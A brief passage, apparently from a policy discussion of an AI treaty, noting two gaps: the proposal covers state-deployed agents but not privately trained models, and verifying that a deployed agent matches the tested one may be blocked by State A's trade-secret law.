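That would leave two gaps. The proposal covers agents that states deploy, but a private company trained the model in State A, so the treaty would have to require developers to use such agents too. Someone would also have to check that the agent running in the data centre was the one that had passed the test, and the information needed for that check might also be secret under State A's Industrial Secrets Act.
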